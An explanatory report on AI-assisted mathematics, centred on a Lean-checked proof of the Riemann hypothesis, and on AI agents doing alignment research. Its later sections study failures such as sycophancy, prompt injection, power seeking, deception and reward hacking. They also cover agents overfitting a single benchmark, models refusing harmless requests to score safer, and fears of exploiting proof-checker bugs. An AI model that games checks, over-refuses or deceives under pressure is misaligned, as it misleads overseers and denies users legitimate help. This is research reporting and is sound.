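The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May is an earlier example. Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly faster than n. For any exponent above 1, the number of pairs would stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Noga Alon, one of the mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof, also assessed its importance in a comment that OpenAI published. He said he had heard Erdős mention the problem in several lectures, and he called the answer surprising. He also noted that the proof uses fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory, a subject that seems remote from points on a plane. This gives geometers a place to look for further ideas.

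In a November 2026 paper, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a major result, a fast algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog.

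In these cases people made results simpler, easier to place and more useful to others, which are all improvements by Thurston's standard. Nobody compared their work with what a model would have produced if asked to simplify its own proof. AGMAI believes that language models can easily make substantial improvements to a first draft, and it wants labs to use them for that before asking mathematicians to help. It doubts only that current models meet the standard mathematicians expect in explaining results and giving credit. Models may therefore take over some of the writing too, and the early stages of digestion may go faster than Tao feared.

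Experts were also eager to read these results. Theorists dropped other work for the Exponential Time Hypothesis because so much of their field had been built on it. An ordinary result among the 372 might interest a dozen specialists who are all busy with something else, so the unclaimed proofs in the Erdős database are a better guide to what may happen to it.

Competition can leave mathematicians too little time to digest AI-generated proofs, even when they want to. According to Klainerman, Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge came under pressure to release their own results on fluids before they had time to turn the generated proofs into readable arguments. Buckmaster also wanted readers to know that the ideas behind the work came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which a proof released in a hurry might not have made clear.

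### What mathematicians expect to do next

The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) reports that researchers at a Stanford symposium that spring broadly agreed on which hard parts of mathematics were still human: defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter. But according to Klainerman, Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, ended his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July by predicting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, so people would also lose their lead in choosing questions and forming concepts.

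Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible because of its effect on young mathematicians, but he also has arguments against it. He argues that famous open problems suit AI because people have already formulated the question and developed the concepts and methods. A machine that is good at solving such problems might still be unable to start a new field. Machines also improve by optimising something that people specify, and he asks what a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. Finally, language models learn from finished papers, which leave out most of the thinking that led to them.

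The October results fit the first argument, at least in part. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together, although it also proves a new result. Plenty of admired human proofs combine old methods too. Since OpenAI gave the model its problems, the release provides very little evidence about whether the model could have come up with good ones.

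The other two arguments are weaker. Nobody knows how to write down an objective for inventing calculus, but Newton didn't have one either, and training a system for one purpose can give it abilities that nobody specified. Klainerman accepts that such abilities appear, but only within a space of possibilities that people have defined. Mathematicians learn a great deal from papers that leave out how their authors thought, as Tao did from Bourgain's. So Tsimerman's forecast remains possible, but to support it he needs evidence that machines produce concepts mathematicians go on to use, which a count of solved problems can't provide.

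Other mathematicians object to the new role even if people can keep it. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) observes that most of his colleagues entered the field because they enjoy getting lost in a problem, and that it's hard to keep struggling when a chatbot can supply the answer in seconds. He thinks the profession has been too quick to equate "AI for mathematics" with asking machines for proofs, and he argues for a broader and more hopeful view of what mathematicians could do with AI. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said that the October release had "annihilated" his field. Klainerman reports that he compares such releases to strip mining because they extract results without sustaining the people who develop the ideas.

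Duminil-Copin also fears that mathematicians will stop sharing unfinished ideas if a company can turn those ideas into theorems before they do. Less sharing would hold back AI systems as well as mathematicians. Tao points out that these systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reworking into a clear form.

Many people in the field are grieving for work they expected to do all their lives. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk that Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, gave at Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He told about 150 students and staff that their profession might cease to exist, and they interrupted him with angry questions on almost every slide. Aaronson wrote the same week that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

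Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two mathematicians at MIT, offer the most detailed plan for how the profession could carry on. In *Mathematics of the Future*, they want it to give up its "ownership culture", in which careers depend on proving theorems first and publishing many papers. Mathematicians would instead earn a reputation for deep understanding, judgment and the ability to explain. They could interpret what AI produces, repair and formalise the existing literature, and explore parts of mathematics that nobody had time for.

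Etingof and Gerovitch think society will still pay for this. They say people will have to formulate questions and decide which matter most, but concede that AI may eventually do that better too. Their other reasons depend less on people outperforming machines. Students want human teachers, donors have left money that universities can spend only on mathematics, and a human culture needs people who can interpret it. These reasons could preserve many jobs, as spectators preserve professional chess, but they aren't evidence that mathematicians improve the results.

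The plan also needs young people who can understand difficult mathematics, and AI threatens the usual way of training them. Klainerman notes that doctoral students normally begin by studying somebody else's result and extending it a little, which AI can now do for them. A student could finish a doctorate with several theorems but little ability to judge a theorem. Tao would restrict AI quite tightly in training for this reason. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge students and potential colleagues more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less on papers.

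## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that people are still working to understand

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on fluids, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. Within about a day, computers had confirmed that the proof was correct, though nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain all of it. Mathematicians then began turning it into something people could read, mostly with the help of AI.

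The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any limit. For a limit of one million, it gives about 78,628, while the true number is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann related the size of these errors to the zeros of a function called zeta, which are the points where it equals zero. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which can be plotted on a plane with their real part as the horizontal coordinate. Zeta has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2, so that they lie on a single vertical line.

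If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in counting primes up to x is never much larger than the square root of x. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes this as the best possible control. For x = 10^24, the error would be at most around 10^12. OpenAI's October theorem, which ruled out zeros with real parts above 7/8, allowed errors of around 10^21.

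### The August result

In an earlier attempt in August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased Claude research model to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it found a related result about the share of nontrivial zeros that mathematicians can prove are on the line. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the proven minimum rose from 41.6% to 67.2%.

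According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the work and how it related to earlier results. Another employee, Eric Easley, produced a Lean proof with Claude.

Raising this share further would not have settled the hypothesis. Even if 100% of the zeros were on the line in the long run, there could still be infinitely many exceptions. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, yet there are infinitely many squares. Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

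Specialists could use the August result within weeks. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of it by Lamzouri from September and a paper by Knausgård from October that raised the figure to 67.35%. Claude had missed the goal a person chose for it, but had answered another question that number theorists cared about.

### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge had hoped to work on the hypothesis since he was a student, and he had studied many parts of number theory with it in mind. In his note, he says that he and Claude began with a simplified version of the problem in which two different ideas worked together. One had already produced a simple new proof of a famous result related to the hypothesis. Alpöge then found the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, by his account, Claude went far ahead of him.

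The guiding analogy was with Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of certain equations. Suppose a polynomial of degree 100 is zero at every solution. Such a polynomial has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial is so flat at each solution that each one counts as ten zeros, there are at most ten solutions. The number of times a zero counts is called its multiplicity, and mathematicians find it by differentiating the polynomial. There is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the ordinary Riemann hypothesis.

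Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function on one space into a highly symmetric function on another. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that Alpöge set the direction and Claude proposed the chain. Claude also suggested its length, about √X lifts for primes up to X. Alpöge says this was one of tens of moments when Claude left him in awe, and he expects it to astonish other mathematicians.

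Alpöge knew little about this part of the subject. He warns that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing its summary and may be writing nonsense. He released the proof before mastering the mathematics around it, and published only the Lean version because he thought it wrong to post an enormous text that nobody could read. He said he would do his best to understand the argument, give talks about it and write it up properly.

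So a person supplied the goal and the main analogy, and a machine supplied most of the proof. The only evidence for this division is Alpöge's own account, including a timeline that Claude compiled, which starts in early October. A plain request to prove the hypothesis had failed in August, which suggests that his guidance mattered. But the two attempts may have used different models and very different amounts of computing, so we can't tell from them whether Claude would have succeeded without him.

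Alpöge also gives some credit to OpenAI, because he recognised an argument among its recent results as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. This is one of the few recorded cases of a mathematician seeing a connection to a much larger problem in another company's AI-assisted work.

### How the argument works

Bartosz Naskręcki published an illustrated guide to the proof on the day of its release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two better-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the hypothesis.

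The estimate concerns a weighted sum over the primes up to x, minus its predicted value. If zeta had a zero to the right of the line, this difference would repeatedly rise well above what the hypothesis allows as x grew. To rule out such zeros, it is therefore enough to prove that the difference never rises that far once x is large, however far it falls. The last step uses a symmetry of zeta. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so ruling out zeros on the right also rules them out on the left.

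The proof of the estimate bounds the volume of a box from above and below. The box is in a space with a huge number of dimensions, and its edges are a large family of automorphic forms, which are functions with a great many symmetries. One calculation shows that if the prime sum is too large, the box must be small. But another shows that the box can't be very small, for much the same reason that a nonzero whole number can't be smaller than 1, so the prime sum can't be too large.

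In Baiying Liu's written proof, the logarithm of the volume per dimension is at least A − 3L and at most A − mR + L, leaving out some smaller terms (*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives the full version). Here A is the same number in both bounds, L is an allowance for error, R is the suitably scaled excess in the prime sum, and m is the number of theta lifts in the chain. Together, the bounds give mR ≤ 4L.

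If L is 5, a chain of 10 lifts shows that R is at most 2, and a chain of 1,000 lifts shows that it is at most 0.02. A longer chain tightens the bound, as higher multiplicity did for Stepanov. If the allowance for error stays small, using about √x lifts makes the bound shrink roughly like 1/√x, which is what the hypothesis requires. Showing that the allowance stays small takes up most of the proof and draws on several of the most technical areas of modern number theory.

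### What the computers confirmed

According to Huxiu, Alpöge made his announcement the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and some people suspected a commercial motive. Alpöge denied this and called the timing horrible. Outsiders could check the Lean files themselves, so they didn't need to trust him about the mathematics.

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for testing any Lean proof, especially one by an AI, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the new proof passed all four tests.

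| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what it should? | It is Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement |
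| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, reports compiling all 175,187 files and listing the axioms that the final theorems depend on. A Lean author can leave a gap in a proof with a placeholder called "sorry", which would appear in this list as an extra axiom. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as equal.

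The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. A checker called nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Older versions of con-leche couldn't process one kind of definition in the proof, and a third checker ran out of time on five files until Sutherland raised its time limit. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran similar checks and found no errors.

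Checkers can have bugs too. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche*, a post of 3 December 2026, that AI models became very good at finding such bugs this year. Some people feared that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove, although Breitner hasn't seen one do this without being told to try. In response, he created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound.

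Breitner built a forerunner of con-leche with Claude, and Huxiu credits Claude with con-leche's core. Sutherland and Rubinstein also ran their checks with Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's AI therefore helped check a proof it had helped write. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but nanoda and Lean's own kernel also accepted the proof, and many people ran the programs on their own machines.

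Another objection was that a condition used inside the proof is trivially true, which might make parts of the argument empty. Schiller (2026) responded in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* by rebuilding the archive and tracing which theorems depend on which. A trivial condition in the middle of a proof may be pointless, but it can't make a false conclusion follow, because the kernel still checks every step. The condition would be a problem only if it appeared in the statement of the final theorem.

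### The lines a person has to read

No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If a faulty definition made the zeta function equal to 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros. The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis would then be trivially true, and every checker would accept a valid proof of it.

Buzzard gives an example of how easily a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this uses Lean's type of natural numbers, which includes 0. The formal version is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

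The Riemann hypothesis is stated in a single line of code, which has a similar history. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. If negative even numbers were not excluded, the trivial zeros would make the statement false.

The formal statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, which happens to be about −0.977. David Loeffler, who built this part of Mathlib with Michael Stoll, first announced a version without the exclusion, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The omission turned out to be harmless, but if the assigned value had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would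 have been false.

People can also test a definition by proving familiar facts with it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that their project included a proof of Dirichlet's classical theorem on primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof impossible.

Alpöge's release also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe primes in such sequences. Three of its formal statements first appeared in the release, so fewer people had read them before. *The Twenty Lines* shows that a small change would have made two of them false. These two cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0, and they would fail if they also included a real part of exactly 0, because some of these functions have zeros there.

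This was an easy case, because a number theorist can read about twenty lines in an afternoon. Buzzard describes a harder case, the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, since a garbled version would probably be false. A successful proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

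A Lean file can also be free of mistakes but not prove the paper's main theorem, so a reader who sees only "checked in Lean" may trust more than the computer confirmed. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. In one of these papers, the claimed result is Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the conjecture's corollaries.

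### From 17 million lines to 700 pages

Naskręcki's guide split the proof into 14 components and linked them to the Lean files, so by the end of the first day people could see the overall route. Anyone who wanted to know why the hard estimate was true still had to read the code.

Rubinstein posted a 164-page explanation on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. It covers only the zeta function and aims for the style of classical number theory. The draft shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main inequality and works out the simplest case of the construction in full. It reduces the inequality itself to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright. So a reader can learn exactly what the difficult part of the proof has to achieve, but not how it does so.

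Others tried to map the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* draws every file as a rectangle coloured by area of mathematics. A program estimated the areas, and its labels matched a language model's reading only about half the time. Jay (2026) reported in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that only one of the files contained comments, so there was little else to indicate each file's area.

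Jay also reports a community project's finding that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The proof was long mainly because of how Claude had written it, so somebody had to rewrite it.

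On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a new version that proves the same five theorems. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) records that he credits his colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and a readable edition with explanations has about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on a 12-core computer. Rubinstein and Sutherland checked the new version, and six kernels accepted the compact edition.

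The rewriting showed how much of the original was unnecessary and produced a version short enough for people to study. But that version is still 76,000 lines of Lean, and short code isn't always easy to follow. A reader can confirm that each lemma leads to the next without seeing why anyone would have chosen that route.

Reports conflict on the proof's length in ordinary mathematical writing. Alpöge's note mentioned a generated text of more than 250,000 pages, and many news stories repeated the figure. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 23 November Alpöge called the figure a joke, and that the real length was 60,000 pages. Neither text is public. Jay had used the larger figure to estimate that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages. The same calculation with 60,000 gives about 310.

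Liu's paper appeared at the end of November and is about 700 pages long. It follows the readable edition of Sernau's version but proves the generalised hypothesis without relying on any Lean code, citing the published literature where it can. It therefore sets out to prove the difficult inequality that Rubinstein had left as thirteen hypotheses. Lean guarantees that the theorem is true, but not that Liu's text proves it correctly. People will have to check the text in the usual way, and Liu already thanks one reader for finding an error.

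### How much of the explaining people did

Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, argues that once a computer can check proofs, human judgment is needed instead before the proof, to decide what the formal statement should be, and after it, to understand why the theorem is true.

The Riemann proof supports the first half of this argument well. People wrote Mathlib's statement years earlier, found a weakness in it and corrected it. The second half needs more care, because AI did much of the work to make the proof understandable. Claude helped Sernau shorten it. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude and with models from OpenAI and Google. Liu used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for drafting, reasoning, checking references and looking for mistakes. AI agents also produced a unit-by-unit reading of the compact edition, which no person had refereed when Fukui wrote.

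Translating the machine results would have gone much more slowly if only people could do it, but people decided what kind of translation to make. Rubinstein wanted a classical account of the simplest case, Sernau wanted one edition for brevity and another for readers, and Liu wanted a proof that didn't depend on Lean. These were choices of goal, like the astronomical targets physicists gave Urania. Nobody has compared the results with what the same models would have written on their own, so we don't know how much the people improved them.

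A model can write a clear explanation overnight, but a mathematician who wants to use the ideas still has to learn them. The Chinese news site ScienceNet (2026) reports that Tao expected the proof to take considerable time to digest. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was inclined to believe the proof but also thought its ideas would take time to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its Millennium Prize requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

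Some evidence suggests that the ideas are already useful elsewhere. Liu reports that on 29 November he and the company AxiomMath independently released papers extending the result to a wider class of zeta functions. The papers share a central strategy but reach the result in different ways. Such extensions are weaker evidence of human understanding than they would have been a few years ago, because an AI system may have done some of the work.

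Fukui's own experience is a small example of learning from this kind of work. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The referee couldn't point to an error but thought there probably was one, and suggested that he write the proof in Lean with the help of AI agents. The agents did most of the typing. To formalise the last step, Fukui had to state one claim separately, and he then saw that his paper didn't prove it.

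A comparable test for the Riemann proof would be whether Alpöge, Liu or anyone else can give the expert-level talk Tao asks for and answer specialists' questions without consulting the model.

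## AI systems doing AI research under human direction

Once the Riemann proof was in Lean, nobody needed an expert's opinion on whether it was correct. Research on AI can rarely be checked so conclusively. Most of it is experimental. Researchers change how they train a model, see how its behaviour changes and decide what to try next. AI agents can now run many of these experiments on their own for a few dollars an hour. Researchers still have to choose the problem, choose the measure and judge whether a better score means a better model.

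Researchers call the skill behind such choices "research taste". Sherburn (2026) defines it in *TasteVal* as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Several studies in 2026 tried to measure it, and AI did much better on some parts than on others.

### Ten failures turned into scores

The most detailed study is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models.

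| Failure | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request because it comes in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Grabbing power or doing harm for needless advantage, for example in text-based games |
| Deception | Contradicting, under pressure, what the model says when asked plainly |
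| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied text doesn't support |
| Social bias | Describing people differently because of their gender or race |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it doesn't belong |
| Reward hacking | Chasing a score instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

For each failure, the researchers chose three to five public tests, or benchmarks. On each benchmark, they graded a method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect one. If the original model scores 60% and the retrained model 80%, the method has closed half the gap.

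The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gaps scores 34%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 47%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by making progress only on the easiest one.

The agents could use any training method and could build their own training data or take it from permitted public sources. They couldn't train on the benchmarks or copy answers from a stronger model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a method counted only if the model didn't get clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading each other's results and a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. According to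 Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

### One human attempt against 150

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the ten failures. The recruits had up to eight hours to write out a training method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented each idea faithfully and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

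The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents averaged 8.6 hours.

The agents' margin looks larger against the average human researcher than against the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human method, so the best human method must have closed well over half the gap.

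The contest was also uneven. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and had no chance to improve them, while the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The measurements are noisy, so some of that best score is luck. For the first several hours, on average, the best human idea scored higher than anything the agents had tried. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

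The best methods from humans and from AI agents for reducing deception were similar. The small model in this test correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but may give another answer if a user offers a $200 tip for hearing what they want to hear. Both methods train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. The human method focuses on questions where the model had changed its answer under pressure. The agents' method uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

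Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helped the agents. They started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made their search more varied at first, but the variety was gone after about 20 methods.

This differs from the search for gravitational-wave detectors, where expert guidance improved the agents' designs. One possible reason is that the alignment agents already had much human guidance from published research. When Chen and colleagues cut off internet access in the sycophancy work, agents with the survey of earlier research closed 29% of the gap, and agents without it closed 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

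### Choosing the measure and testing the gains

Before the agents started, people had identified the failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. They kept a benchmark only if the answers marked as correct were correct and the bad responses showed the failure being tested rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

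The decision to score methods on several different tests together improved the outcome more than any of the human research ideas did. When agents working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Agents given a single jailbreak benchmark also produced methods that hardly helped on others.

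A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment, agents tried to correct ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, but the resulting model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt without this fault got 22. The researchers had expected this form of Goodhart's law and added a check for it.

After the agents finished, Chen and colleagues checked whether the higher scores reflected real improvements. They tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response. The top-ranked methods improved on the original models for all ten failures on the unseen benchmarks, and the selected methods did so for almost all ten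 under Petri.

However, the agents' final gains may have meant little. Petri grades deception from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered the original model's score from 7.5 to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they could have missed small gains near the top of the ranking.

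The check on general ability was also loose. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. They passed the check because the test had too few questions to distinguish drops of that size from chance. A person deciding whether to use one of these methods would need to know about these drops, which the agents' score doesn't reflect.

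### Choosing between research proposals

The agents in that study received a problem that people had already judged worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied that kind of judgment by testing whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from 93 real ones by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. It worked out what questions might have motivated them, then wrote new proposals to address those questions. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1, for a typical AI idea, to 5, for something a full-time safety researcher might propose. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

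At first, when one of the researchers preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher had the same preference 53% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only cases where the first researcher was strongly confident.

Baig and colleagues then selected pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. For each pair, they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. One person supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

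To estimate how well people would do on this test, the team compared these answers with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. The scores agreed with the answers in 77% of the 85 pairs that weren't ties. The limit of ten appearances meant dropping some pairs, and other ways of dropping them would have given between 70% and 82%.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 AI models, with 60%, and the others scored between 41% and 59%. On 92 pairs, 60% means about 55 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. With 19 models, one could easily have reached 60% by luck. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real ability. But models that are better in general weren't clearly better at this. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, ahead of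 the much stronger Opus 5 with 51%.

None of the nine models released after Fable 5 matched its score, and four scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, did worst, with 41%. A model could score below chance by consistently favouring qualities the researchers dislike, but with so few pairs, it could also be bad luck.

Baig and colleagues found one such preference in the models, which kept rewarding proposals for answering the question well even when told to judge them on their merits instead. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. The models also gave little weight to novelty when choosing, although their answers matched the researchers' overall preferences moderately well when they were asked directly which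 of two proposals was more novel. Some of the gap may therefore come from different priorities rather than a failure to recognize what is good about a proposal.

### Agreeing with experts and being right

Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the researchers preferred the better projects. The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion.

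The researchers' reasons for disagreeing show what a better test would need. Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle many of these. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. No experiment can settle how much novelty is worth, so these disagreements are closer to judgment in the economists' sense. The most common of the remaining causes, at 17%, was that somebody had misread the proposal.

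An AI could lose marks in TASTE for disagreeing with the experts even if it predicted the results of experiments better than they did. The gap between 60% and 77% therefore measures how closely the model's preferences match those of these researchers. To find out who chooses better, someone would have to fund projects that only the AI liked and projects that only the experts liked, then compare the results.

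In December 2025 the team entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for Anthropic's research fellowship. People had picked the two from 40, and the selectors didn't know that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last. An AI could evidently write a proposal that looked average to experts, but people had done much of the choosing, and their choices included the proposal that came last.

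### Does a score make the difference?

The agents made rapid progress on the ten failures, but models have made little or no progress at choosing between proposals. An obvious explanation is that attempts to fix the failures could be scored, while proposals could be judged only by opinion. An agent that can score its results can try 150 methods and keep the best, so it doesn't need to be good at guessing which will work.

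This depends on experiments being short. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take 75 hours of training. At a week each, they would take nearly three years if run one after another, and guessing well which ones to try would matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues expect experiment length to become a problem, because some failures may appear only when an AI has been working for days.

The same explanation fits an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to match a strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

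*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is risky to automate research whose results can't be scored. Agents could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice. The researchers would then believe they had made a model safe when they hadn't. If they knew they had no solution, they could keep looking for one or hold the model back.

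Sherburn's results seem to contradict the idea that AI is weak at judgment. In each of eight TasteVal tasks, a model or a human expert receives a fixed research problem, designs experiments, and uses the results to decide what to do next. A separate agent writes all the code, so programming ability doesn't affect the comparison. A participant who matches an expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small.

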